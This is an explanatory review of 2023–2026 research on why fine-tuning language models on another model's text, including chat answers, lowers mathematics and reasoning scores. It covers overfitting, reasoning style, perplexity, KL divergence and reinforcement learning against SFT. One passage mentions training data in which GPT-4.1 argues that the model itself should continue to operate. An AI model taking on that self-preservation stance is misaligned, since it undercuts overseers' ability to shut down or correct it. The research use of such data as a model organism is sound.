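Solutions from another teacher, DeepSeek-R1, produced a similar pattern, and so did a set of long programming solutions. But more training helps only if the solutions are worth learning and the model can learn them, and some scores never fully recovered. Granite-4.1-8B, from IBM, fell from 74.5 to 20.1 on MATH-500 at step 20 and ended at 92.9. Its IFEval score fell from 55.2 to 26.5 and recovered only to 42.3, so this model did lose some of its ability to follow rules. Qwen3-14B never recovered its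 programming score after training on NuminaMath, despite the same eight passes.

Repetition did little harm. In one experiment, Ren and colleagues compared eight passes through 2,500 long solutions with one pass through 20,000, keeping the number of steps and the number of items per step the same. Training on the smaller set gave higher scores on both AIME (61.7 against 48.0) and IFEval (63.4 against 59.8). Bekbayev and colleagues saw the opposite with ordinary conversations. Long solutions are harder to fit, so a model may learn only their surface features in a single pass.

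To find out when overfitting sets in, the team doubled training to sixteen passes. They first used the usual learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, and gradually reduced it. The model finished with 68.7 on AIME and showed no general decline. They then doubled the learning rate and kept it constant. The AIME score peaked at 56.7 after four passes and dropped to 37.0 by the end, while the LiveCodeBench score fell from 51.3 to 30.9. The final model still scored well above its base model in mathematics but below it in programming and on IFEval.

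So overfitting is possible with long solutions, but in these experiments it took rather extreme settings. This doesn't contradict the decline that Fu and colleagues observed, because they trained older base models in a different way on a mixture of general instructions. We can't assume either pattern for a mixture like Magpie's, which has few long chains of thought. Testing the model at several points during training would show which one applies.

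### What a rising GSM8K score can hide

Test scores can also miss overfitting if the test resembles the training data too closely. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) checks for such overfitting by joining pairs of GSM8K questions so that the second depends on the answer to the first.

One example links two questions. In the first, there are 27 unicorns left in the world, a third of them live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female, so there are 6 female Scottish unicorns. In the second, Peter's locker is a quarter as big as Zack's, and Zack's is half as big as Timothy's. The answer to the first question is the size of Peter's locker in cubic inches, so Zack's is 24 cubic inches and Timothy's is 48. Neither question is harder than an ordinary GSM8K problem.

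If a model answers a share S₁ of the first questions and S₂ of the second questions correctly when they appear separately, it should solve about S₁ × S₂ of the pairs. The reasoning gap is

Δ = S_comp − S₁ × S₂

where S_comp is the share of pairs it actually solves. A model that scores 90% on each set should solve about 81% of the pairs. If it solves only 70%, the gap is −11 points. Most of the models in the study had a negative gap, and it was usually larger for small models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-IT, a model specialised in mathematics, solved more than 80% of the competition problems in MATH but fewer than 60% of these pairs.

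Hosseini and colleagues then fine-tuned the Gemma 2 base model with 27 billion parameters on GSM8K's training questions and tested it after 50, 100 and 400 steps. Its scores on the ordinary GSM8K test and on the pairs both improved up to step 100. By step 400 the ordinary GSM8K score had risen further, but the score on the pairs, which use the same arithmetic in a slightly different setting, had dropped.

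This is clearer evidence of harmful overfitting than the loss ratio, because it directly shows a related skill getting worse. However, it comes from training on a single narrow task, and a broad chat mixture may not have the same effect. The team ran the experiment with the human-written solutions and again with solutions the model had written itself that reached the correct answer. The late drop appeared in both cases, though training on the model's own solutions generally gave higher scores on both tests.

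## Why can chat answers from another model lower mathematics scores?

A finished assistant can get worse at mathematics when developers train it on another model's answers to ordinary chat questions, even if those answers contain no mathematics. In May 2026, a group of AI safety researchers published experiments on why this happens. They tentatively concluded that the training pushes the assistant to reason like the other model, which it does less well than reasoning in its own way.

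### Which scores fell

The group's student models had already been trained as assistants, including three Qwen models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1. The group trained each student to reproduce a teacher's answers to the Alpaca instructions, mostly using LoRA instead of training all the weights. They then tested the students on 200 problems each from IFEval, MMLU, MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems.

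The students largely kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU, but some did much worse on MATH-500 and the olympiad problems than before training. The loss varied a lot between pairs of student and teacher. It remained when the group removed the simple mathematics problems from Alpaca and trained the students again, so bad answers to those problems cannot fully explain it.

The samples were small. On 200 problems, the standard error is 2.8 points for a score of 80% and 3.5 points for a score of 50%, so by the rule of thumb for paired comparisons, a change must reach about 5.5 to 7 points to be distinguishable from chance. The larger mathematics losses presumably pass that threshold, but a loss of three or four points on IFEval or MMLU could have gone undetected.

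De la Fuente and Conmy report a similar loss in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026). They trained Qwen3-32B on almost 10,000 answers that Claude Opus had written from the viewpoint of a philosophy of impermanence. Qwen's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, fell from about 70% to 48%.

### Why long problems suffer most

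The students answered each MMLU question with a single token, while MATH-500 and olympiad problems usually need a long chain of thought. Scores also fell more on the harder levels of MATH-500 than on the easier ones. The group took this as a sign that the training mainly harms long reasoning.

A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates why length could matter so much. Suppose a solution has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and it never corrects a mistake. If the steps are independent, the probability of a correct solution is

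P = pⁿ

The table shows what happens if training lowers p from 98% to 95%.

| Steps in the solution | Correct at 98% per step | Correct at 95% per step | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% | 3 |
| 5 | 90% | 77% | 13 |
| 10 | 82% | 60% | 22 |
| 20 | 67% | 36% | 31 |

A small drop in per-step accuracy is hard to detect on one-step questions but severely lowers scores on long ones. A three-point loss would be within the noise of a 200-question test, so a stable MMLU score doesn't show that a model's reasoning is unharmed. Unlike the mistakes assumed in the table, real ones aren't independent, and models sometimes correct them. A model that stopped checking its work would do even worse than the table shows.

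GPQA fits this account. Its questions are multiple-choice, like those in MMLU, but Qwen3-32B reasons at length before choosing an answer.

Long reasoning can also fail to end. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained all of Qwen3-32B's weights on the Claude answers, the share of responses with a readable final answer fell from about 98% to 71%. A higher length limit would hardly have helped, because the trained model usually answered fairly early or not at all. It tended to leave the harder questions unfinished. Even on questions it finished, the trained model was less accurate than the original, so unreadable answers explain only part of the loss.

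### Imitation of a weaker teacher

One possible explanation is that the student learns to perform at its teacher's level. Chat answers contain little mathematics, but a weak model's text may differ from a strong model's in many small ways, and a student that learns to match that text might also fall to the weak model's level in mathematics.

The group's results don't support a weaker teacher as the main cause. Qwen students also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both stronger models. The group then fitted a line relating each student's loss to the difference between its score and its teacher's. The line predicted a substantial loss when the two scored the same, and no loss only when the teacher scored about 13 points higher.

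That figure is rough because the Llama models, which were poor at mathematics and whose answers tended to harm other models, largely determined the line. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.389. A weak teacher may well make scores worse, but using a strong one doesn't guarantee that they won't fall.

De la Fuente and Conmy provide a better-controlled comparison. GPT-4.1 first wrote two sets of answers, one showing concern for animals and the other arguing that the model itself should continue to operate. Different models then rewrote these answers to make the reasons more explicit, and the team trained Qwen3.5-4B on each version. The questions and first drafts were the same for each rewriting model.

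| Model that rewrote the answers | GPQA accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None (student before training) | 72.7–74.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, the student itself | 67.2% and 68.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67.5% and 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 5 | 57.1–60.4% |

Text from the larger Qwen model did no more harm than the student's own, while text from Sonnet 5, a strong Anthropic model, did about as much harm as GPT-4.1's. Similarity to the student seems to matter more than the teacher's strength. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) suggests the same for mathematical training data. It paired five students with eleven teachers that had each solved the same 5,000 problems, and the students' results varied widely from pair to pair.

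The experiment with rewritten answers is weaker evidence about mathematics. On 400 MATH problems, the animal-welfare students lost some accuracy whether the student or another model had rewritten the answers. Unlike on GPQA, accuracy did not clearly fall further when another model had rewritten them.

### Text that the student finds improbable

Another possibility is that improbable text does the harm. Improbable tokens have the most influence on training, so they could push the weights a long way in directions that have nothing to do with mathematics. The usual measure is perplexity,

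perplexity = exp(L / T)

where L is the SFT loss on an answer and T is its number of tokens. A perplexity of 2 means that the student is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

In the Alpaca experiments, the perplexity of the teacher's answers correlated only weakly with the damage. The group also trained students to continue lists of three-digit numbers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written. These lists had higher perplexity than the chat answers but did much less harm.

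The number lists show that improbable text isn't always harmful. They are improbable because almost any number could come next, whereas a chat answer can be improbable because the student would have worded the same content differently. Average perplexity doesn't distinguish between these two causes, so it may predict damage poorly across different kinds of text and better within one kind.

In De la Fuente and Conmy's comparison of rewritten answers, the teachers whose text had lower probability under the student model did more harm. This is only a correlation, because the teachers also differed in other ways.

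In a more direct experiment on Qwen3-32B, the team kept the most surprising 5% of the Claude tokens in the text but excluded them from the loss, so they served as context but the model wasn't trained to produce them. GPQA accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 48.0% for training on every token. When the team trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the gain was smaller, from 50.5% to 56.6%, and came from a single run. A small number of improbable tokens therefore seems to cause much of the damage. These tokens may occur where the teacher's reasoning style differs from the student's, in which case the perplexity and reasoning-style explanations overlap.

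### Noise in the weights

Training on another model's text might also add something like random noise to the weights. That noise should make the model worse at everything, whatever the context.

To test this, the group trained each student on an equal mix of its own answers and the teacher's. A label in the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation, marked the student's answers as mode A and the teacher's as mode B. The group then gave each trained student the mathematics problems twice, once under each label.

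The student models did worse only in mode B. The weights were the same in both modes and only the label differed, so general noise can't explain the result. The models had learned a less successful way of reasoning in mode B and kept their usual way in the other mode.

This doesn't show that ordinary training on a teacher's answers leaves the old ability equally accessible. The items in mode A kept the student practicing its own way of answering, which probably helped keep it separate from the teacher's. Without those items, the student may start answering in the teacher's way in every context.

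### An unfamiliar reasoning style

The group favors an explanation based on reasoning style, meaning the phrases a model uses when solving problems, how it divides a problem into steps, and when it checks a result. For example, Qwen models often write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language, even in many chat answers, but they stopped doing so after training on chat answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

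In reinforcement learning, an assistant gets better at solving problems by practising on solutions it writes itself. It may therefore reason better in its own style than in another. If training on chat answers from another model changes that style, its mathematics scores can fall even though the answers contained no wrong mathematics.

The main evidence is how quickly the loss can be reversed. The group took students that had got worse after training on Llama-3.1-8B's answers and trained them briefly on chat answers the students had written before that training. This usually restored most of the lost mathematics performance. Training on general chat could hardly have taught the students olympiad mathematics again. Their recovery without more mathematics data also counts against a shortage of mathematics as the cause.

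The drop in scores depended on which model wrote the chat answers. De la Fuente and Conmy mixed 2,956 general instructions into the Claude data for Qwen3-32B. GPQA accuracy was 71.7% when Qwen had answered these instructions itself and 38.9% when a Sonnet model had answered them. In the Sonnet case, only about half of the GPQA responses had a readable final answer. Each figure comes from one training run, but the difference is very large.

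Drift from the original training text could also explain these results. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) argues that models forget because training makes them drift from the text they originally learned, and that training on self-generated text limits this drift. A student's own chat answers could therefore limit forgetting even if reasoning style didn't matter. Most of the paper's experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, so it's uncertain how far the results apply to large assistants.

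In its second test, the group gave a trained Qwen model the beginning of a solution that Qwen had written before the training and let it continue, which improved its accuracy. The start of a good solution would help almost any model, so the group gave the same openings to Llama models as a control. The trained Qwen model improved much faster, which suggests that, besides supplying a few correct steps, the openings returned it to its old way of reasoning.

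The number lists also fit this explanation. They contain no sentences or reasoning, so the student has little opportunity to pick up the teacher's habits from them.

### Reasoning that training leaves alone

The group also trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on a teacher's direct answers, then tested them with the chain of thought turned back on. Their mathematics scores fell less than when they answered without it. The style explanation predicts this, because the models do their mathematics in the chain of thought and the training covered only direct answers.

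Leaving reasoning out of the training data isn't always safe. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) trained four reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no separate chain of thought. Qwen3-8B's default format put an empty reasoning section before each answer, and the model learned to leave that section empty. After training, it produced a complete chain of thought on only 60% of a sample of GSM8K questions.

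Qwen3-8B still reasoned on 60% of the questions, and evidently reasoned well, since it answered 98% of them correctly. Its overall accuracy was 80%, so it must have answered only about half of the other 40% correctly. Part of this difference could be due to the questions, if the model tended to skip its reasoning on harder ones.

Excluding the empty section from the loss kept the share of complete chains of thought high on GSM8K. Omitting the section altogether also worked better for Qwen3-8B, but not for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The Llama model produced a complete chain of thought on 58% of GSM8K questions when the section was omitted, compared with 100% when it was present but empty. The protection the safety researchers observed may therefore depend on details of the format and the model.

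### How much of this is style?

The group tried to keep students from picking up the teacher's style by including examples of the teacher's answers in the training prompts and removing them for the tests. The idea is that a student can then learn to write like the teacher only when the prompt includes such examples. This reduced the drop in mathematics scores for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 but helped Llama-70B and Qwen3-4B less. A control prompt without the teacher's answers helped none of the four models.

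However, a model can evidently learn a very odd style and still solve mathematics problems, as long as it wrote the training text itself. The group told models to answer chat questions like a pirate, then trained each model on its own pirate answers with that instruction removed. Scores hardly changed except on IFEval, whose rules pirate speech can break.

"Style" must therefore include habits deeper than vocabulary or tone, such as how a model orders its steps or which ones it works out in full. Qwen's solutions stopped using LaTeX, which may be only a visible sign of such a change. The experiments don't show which habits matter, so the explanation remains rather vague.

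Training on a teacher's answers can cause forgetting even when the teacher is prompted to copy another model's style. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) introduces TESSY, a method that combines teacher and student text. It also tests prompting a teacher to imitate Qwen3-8B's final answers. The teacher's answers looked very similar to Qwen's own, but training on them still caused severe forgetting. The researchers suspect that the prompt had little influence on the teacher's long chains of thought.

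This explanation applies less well to the Magpie students. They started from a base model, which had no way of reasoning learned through reinforcement learning to lose, and their mathematics scores probably changed little. The explanation applies better when a team fine-tunes a finished assistant on chat data from another company's model.

### Style in mathematical training data

In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of style in mathematical training data. Their main student model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, attempted each of 100,000 problems eight times, and they kept one correct solution for each of the roughly 34,000 problems it solved. They then made other versions of the solutions to the same problems.

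In one version, GPT-5.2 corrected flaws in the student's solutions and in the process made them more compact and formal. In another, it corrected the flaws but kept the student's writing style. The team also had a larger Qwen model make corrections in the student's style. The table gives the student's average accuracy on five mathematics tests after training.

| Training solutions | Perplexity for the student | Average accuracy |
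|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, written from scratch | 2.69 | 30.02 |
| Original NuminaMath solutions | 1.89 | 31.28 |
| Student's own, corrected by GPT-5.2 | 1.85 | 34.06 |
| Student's own, corrected by GPT-5.2 in the student's style | 1.78 | 38.21 |
| Student's own | 1.52 | 37.06 |
| Student's own, corrected by the larger Qwen model in the student's style | 1.46 | 39.12 |

The fairest test compares the two sets of corrections by GPT-5.2, although Qian and colleagues emphasise the last row. With the same correcting model and problems, preserving the student's style raised accuracy by about four points, while perplexity fell only from 1.85 to 1.78. The style-preserving corrections also gave a better result than the student's own solutions, even though the corrections had higher perplexity. Accuracy generally falls as perplexity rises in this table, but there are exceptions.

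These results come from a modified form of fine-tuning that gives less weight to tokens to which the student assigns low probability. With ordinary SFT, the student scored 23.26 after training on solutions GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch, which were the most unfamiliar text, and 22.74 after training on its own solutions. It scored 19.60 with corrected solutions and 16.72 with the NuminaMath solutions. These scores contradict the team's statement that the student's own solutions worked best under both methods.

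The scores may also be noisier than they appear. The team says it averaged 16 attempts per problem, but every main result on AIME (30 problems) and AMC (40 problems) matches a whole number of correct answers from a single attempt, which would rarely happen with averages over 16. The student's own solutions had a three-point advantage over the corrected ones, and two thirds of it comes from one test, Minerva Math. The experiment supports the idea that style matters in mathematical data, but it doesn't show that a student always learns best from text like its own.

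### Is the skill erased or unused?

After chat training, a model might answer wrongly because it has lost an ability it needs or because it no longer uses one it still has. The quick recovery in the Alpaca experiments suggests that the ability remains, at least in most cases. Dong and colleagues' results also support this explanation, since a few hundred mathematics solutions restored much of what chat training had suppressed.

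The safety researchers also sampled up to 64 solutions to each olympiad problem from Qwen3-30B, before and after training it on Llama-3.1-8B's answers. The gap between the two versions narrowed as the number of attempts grew, but it didn't close. The trained model could apparently still find many of the solutions, but less often. This is weaker evidence than the recovery tests, because a large number of attempts can hide a real difference in skill.

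Reinforcement learning on olympiad problems often restored performance, but not consistently. The group thought better training settings might have helped. A failure to recover wouldn't prove that the skill was gone, because reinforcement learning can only reward a good solution if the model sometimes produces one.

LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so it could make losses look more reversible than they usually are. The group therefore repeated the main experiments on the students with fewer than 100 billion parameters, this time training all the weights. The Qwen models again got worse only in mode B, and their own chat answers again restored all of their performance.

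Llama-70B, by contrast, got worse in both modes when all its weights were trained, and its own chat answers didn't fully restore its scores. The group suggests that the model had trouble telling its own answers from those of its smaller relative, Llama-3.1-8B, but acknowledges that this wouldn't explain why the problem appeared only with full training. Full training may have caused some lasting damage.

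Before these experiments, Kotha and colleagues argued in 2023 that fine-tuning can hide an ability without removing it, by changing which task a model infers from a prompt. On this view, a fine-tuned model tends to treat a new prompt as another example of the task it was just trained on, even when an older skill would work better. They recovered lost abilities by changing the prompt, without further training.

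In Kotha and colleagues' account, the model takes on the wrong task, while in the Alpaca experiments it seems to take on the right task in the wrong way. Under both accounts, changing the context can bring the ability back, as the mode labels and the borrowed openings did. The accounts may describe the same process if "answer in the teacher's style" counts as a task that the model infers.

### When hidden skills start to disappear

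Two more recent studies suggest that a skill can be hidden first and erased later. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented biographies until it could recall every fact, and then on biographies of new people. Recall of one group of old facts collapsed, partly recovered even though the model never saw those facts again, and then slowly declined.

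They explain the collapse by what the new facts have in common. Let h be the model's internal state when someone asks about an old fact. In a simplified model, early training changes this state at the rate

dh/dt ≈ −α δ̄

where α measures how much the questions about different facts resemble each other, and δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact. All the old states therefore move together, towards the kind of answer that the new facts require. The model stops giving the old answers, but the differences between the old facts survive. Once the model has learned the new facts, training partly reverses the common shift and the old answers return.

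The team tested this by subtracting the common shift from a trained model, which eliminated the collapse. The slow decline at the end happens because small changes specific to each fact keep accumulating, and subtracting a common shift can't repair them.

Thousands of training answers also share the teacher's style, so chat training could plausibly cause a similar shift. But Palit and colleagues studied the recall of facts, and long mathematical arguments may not behave the same way.

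Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found a similar pattern with an artificial grammar. They trained small models on sequences that followed the whole grammar, then on sequences that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules in their output, but they could still interpret those rules in a prompt and lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. A model that learned two languages and then trained on one of them showed a comparable delay.

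The models stopped using a rule after a time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and lost the underlying representation after a time proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate would double the first period and quadruple the second. If the same holds for mathematical skill in large assistants, a student that recovers easily after a short run of chat training might not recover after a very long one, especially at a high learning rate.

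## Does the size of the change in the model predict the loss?

Training a student model on a teacher's answers changes the probabilities it assigns to tokens. Several research teams have measured the size of this change and compared it with the drop in the model's scores. Scores usually fell more in models whose probabilities changed more. But this relationship was much weaker in some experiments than in others, and most of the training data was mathematics, science or code, not conversation.

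### Measuring the shift

The usual measure is KL divergence. If P is the trained model's set of probabilities for the next token and Q is the original model's, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y)), summed over all possible next tokens y

The result is zero if training changed nothing. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If training moves these to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. If training moves them to 0.92 and 0.08, the divergence is about 0.002 nats.

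The measured shift depends on which model comes first, and researchers use both orders. The larger shift is 0.51 nats with the trained model first and 0.37 nats with the original first. The measure with the original model first is most sensitive to old behavior that the trained model has dropped, while the other is most sensitive to new behavior to which the original model assigned low probability.

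The shifts at each token add up over a whole answer. If every token in a 300-token answer shifts by 0.002 nats, the total is 0.6 nats. If 30 of the tokens shift by 0.51 nats, those tokens alone add about 15 nats.

### Why a teacher's text can move a model so far

Averaged over many of the teacher's answers, the SFT loss has two parts:

average loss = H(teacher) + KL(teacher‖student)

H is the entropy of the teacher's answers, which measures how unpredictable they are. Training the student can't change H, so SFT can lower the loss only by bringing the student closer to the teacher, however far away the teacher is. If the teacher orders its steps or lays out equations differently, SFT also trains the student to copy that, even if the student's way worked just as well.

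On-policy data is text that the model generates during training, so it starts from answers the model is already likely to give. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning uses samples of the model's own output, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses samples from the target distribution.

Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its attempts, and training removes the wrong answers while keeping the correct ones in the same proportions. Every correct answer becomes twice as likely, so the shift is log 2, or 0.69 nats for the whole answer, regardless of its length. For a success rate of s, the shift is log(1/s). *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that no other model that always answers correctly is closer to the original by this measure. The necessary shift is larger when the original model succeeds less often,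 reaching 4.6 nats at a success rate of 1%.

### One student and 23 datasets

In *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on 23 public datasets, each cut to 2.5 million tokens of answers. Eight were older mathematics sets, ten contained long chains of thought, and five contained code or general instructions. After each run, they measured the shift (with the trained model first) and the average change in score on five tests of science, general knowledge and programming.

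The rank correlation between the shift and the change in scores was −0.85, so models that shifted more generally lost more. With 23 datasets, so strong a correlation is very unlikely to arise by chance. But the team trained on each dataset only once. They also trained mostly on mathematics and tested other skills, so this experiment doesn't show whether the shift predicts losses in mathematics.

A second experiment did test mathematics. The team prepared three sets of solutions to problems from one dataset, each containing 2 million tokens. One set had DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning, one had only R1's final write-up, and one had the student's own solutions with correct answers. The student's own solutions caused the smallest shift and gave the best results in both mathematics and programming, while the full R1 reasoning caused the largest shift and gave the worst results.

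The three sets probably differed in more than their closeness to the student. Full R1 solutions are much longer, so the same number of tokens covers fewer of them. The student's own set also left out every problem the student had failed to solve.

Timing may also matter. Koh and colleagues trained for a single pass, so their poor result with R1's reasoning could be the low point of an early dip like the one Ren and colleagues saw, though a very small model in their study never recovered. Koh and colleagues used their findings to design SynthSelf, a method that rewrites training answers to suit the student model.

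### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For SFT, they used synthetic mathematics solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and synthetic chemistry answers from GPT-4o. For reinforcement learning, they mostly used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They added no penalty for moving away from the original model.

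The team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method achieved. A single run of each method would have been a poor comparison, because a run that learns less usually also forgets less. With reinforcement learning, the language model improved at the new task while its average on six older tests, none of them mainly about mathematics, hardly changed. With SFT, even small gains in mathematics came with a sharp drop on the older tests.

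To study the cause with less computation, the team trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of a 4, so the network could be right in many ways. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and the team measured how much of that skill it lost. They ran about 500 versions of each training method.

A single curve relating the shift to forgetting fitted the results of both SFT and reinforcement learning, and accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the curve accounted for 71%.

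The team also changed the shift directly, which gives better evidence of a cause than a correlation does. For each picture, they removed the labels with the wrong parity from the network's original probabilities and scaled up the rest. This gives the correct label probabilities closest to the original ones. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from the answers it settles on, and SFT can have the same advantage if it uses suitable answers. However, nobody can calculate the closest correct answers for a language model in this way.

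The proof concerns the divergence with the trained model first, but the best predictor in the experiments was the divergence with the original model first. This difference probably matters little, since the order used in the proof still accounted for 93% of the variation in the small network.

### A weaker correlation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they doubt that the size of the shift fully explains it. They trained four Llama and Qwen assistants with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following explicit instructions, answering MMLU's general-knowledge questions, and playing the number game Countdown. For SFT, they used answers written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and kept only the correct ones.

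The table shows the results for the two larger models. The gain is in points on the training task, and the loss is the average drop on the other two tasks, the MATH competition problems, and two safety tests. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and training task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
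| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chat ability also fell after SFT on Countdown. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval dropped from 41.6% to zero, and Qwen's from 36.5% to 0.4%. This is the reverse of the Magpie pattern, since here training on arithmetic hurt chat ability. After reinforcement learning on the same game, the win rates were 42.0% for Llama and 34.6% for Qwen.

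For the two smaller models, the team also measured the shift on the training task, with the original model first. They included a second kind of SFT, in which the student wrote its own training answers before training began.

| Model and training task | SFT, own answers: shift / loss | SFT, teacher's answers: shift / loss | GRPO: shift / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
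| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

Reinforcement learning always shifted the model much less than SFT and caused a much smaller loss, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. Between the two kinds of SFT, the prediction failed in four of six cases, where the version that shifted the model more caused a smaller loss. Over all 18 results, the correlation between shift and loss was only 0.52.

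Shifts on different tasks aren't comparable. They were far larger on Countdown than on the other tasks, perhaps because the answers were longer. Among the six results for instruction following, a larger shift always went with a larger loss. But this pattern didn't hold within MMLU, where Qwen shifted by 3.0 nats on its own answers and lost 14 points, while Llama shifted by 4.1 nats under reinforcement learning and lost almost nothing. The team estimated each shift from only 100 examples, so small differences may be noise.

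### Where the two explanations differ

Both teams think on-policy data is why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, and that the model can keep its old skills without learning from its wrong answers. When Shenfeld and colleagues sampled answers from the model and trained it only on the correct ones, it retained old skills about as well as it did with GRPO. Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's comparison between answers in the group and still saw little forgetting. That version often learned less, but with Qwen on Countdown it gained slightly more than SFT (11.9 points against 10.4) and lost nothing, while SFT lost 29.2 points.

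The two groups disagree about why on-policy data helps. Shenfeld and colleagues see it as only a convenient way to keep the model close to the original, and think any other way should work as well. Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit to how the model's distribution of answers changes. They picture this distribution as a curve with two humps, one for old skills and one for the model's current attempts at the new task. SFT samples from the target, so it stretches the curve towards the target and draws probability away from the old hump. Reinforcement learning samples from the model itself, so it can move the new hump to the target and leave the old one in place.

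Their simulation showed this pattern, but when the starting curve had only one hump, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than SFT. With two humps, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the target was far away. A curve along one line is a very simple stand-in for a language model, so the simulation provides an intuition but little evidence.

The results for the students' own answers are more useful in practice. These answers start out on-policy but become less so as the model changes during training. This may be why training on them did so much damage in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. When the team had two Qwen models write new answers before each pass through the data, the models matched the accuracy of SFT on the teacher's answers with little or no forgetting.

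Koh and colleagues got good results from answers that the student wrote only once. They trained more gently, using LoRA and one pass over the data, and compared those answers only with text from R1.

### Closeness against correctness

If closeness to the student model matters so much, a wrong solution in a familiar style might teach more than a correct one in an unfamiliar style. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training the base model Gemma-2-2B on competition problems with solutions from several sources. The larger assistant model Gemma-2-27B-IT wrote the synthetic solutions. The researchers told it to invent formulas and reason badly throughout the "flawed" solutions, which they then mixed with correct ones in different proportions.

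| Training solutions | Best score on MATH-500 | Loss at the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 17% | 0.86 |
| Synthetic, correct final answer | 23% | 0.57 |
| Synthetic, wrong final answer | 19% | 0.58 |
| Synthetic, 25% flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
| Synthetic, 50% flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| Synthetic, 75% flawed | 12% | 0.58 |
| Synthetic, all flawed | 8% | 0.59 |

The low starting losses show that the synthetic text was more predictable to Gemma-2-2B than the human text. Over five training runs, the model's average score was 16.2% with human solutions, 18.3% with wrong synthetic ones and 22.3% with correct synthetic ones. The two-point difference between wrong synthetic and human solutions is small for a test with 500 problems. On GSM8K the difference was much larger, with 40% for wrong synthetic solutions and 29% for human ones, but there were only 594 training items of each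 kind.

A solution with a wrong final answer can still be useful. The team read ten such solutions and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with a correct final answer, four had faulty reasoning.

Closeness isn't sufficient, though. All the synthetic sets had nearly the same starting loss, but their scores ranged from 8% to 23%, depending on how sound the solutions were. This fits the earlier evidence that poor solutions can damage a model, and a measure of familiarity would not have shown this difference in quality.

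Chandra and colleagues also had the larger Gemma model paraphrase the human solutions. This raised the 2-billion-parameter model's best score from 17% to 20% and the 9-billion-parameter model's from 30% to 37%. The perplexity of the solutions fell only from 4.00 to 3.87, which seems a small change to produce such gains. In the paper's printed example, the paraphrase also adds the final-answer line that the test prompt requires and the human solution lacks, so some of the improvement may come from the format.

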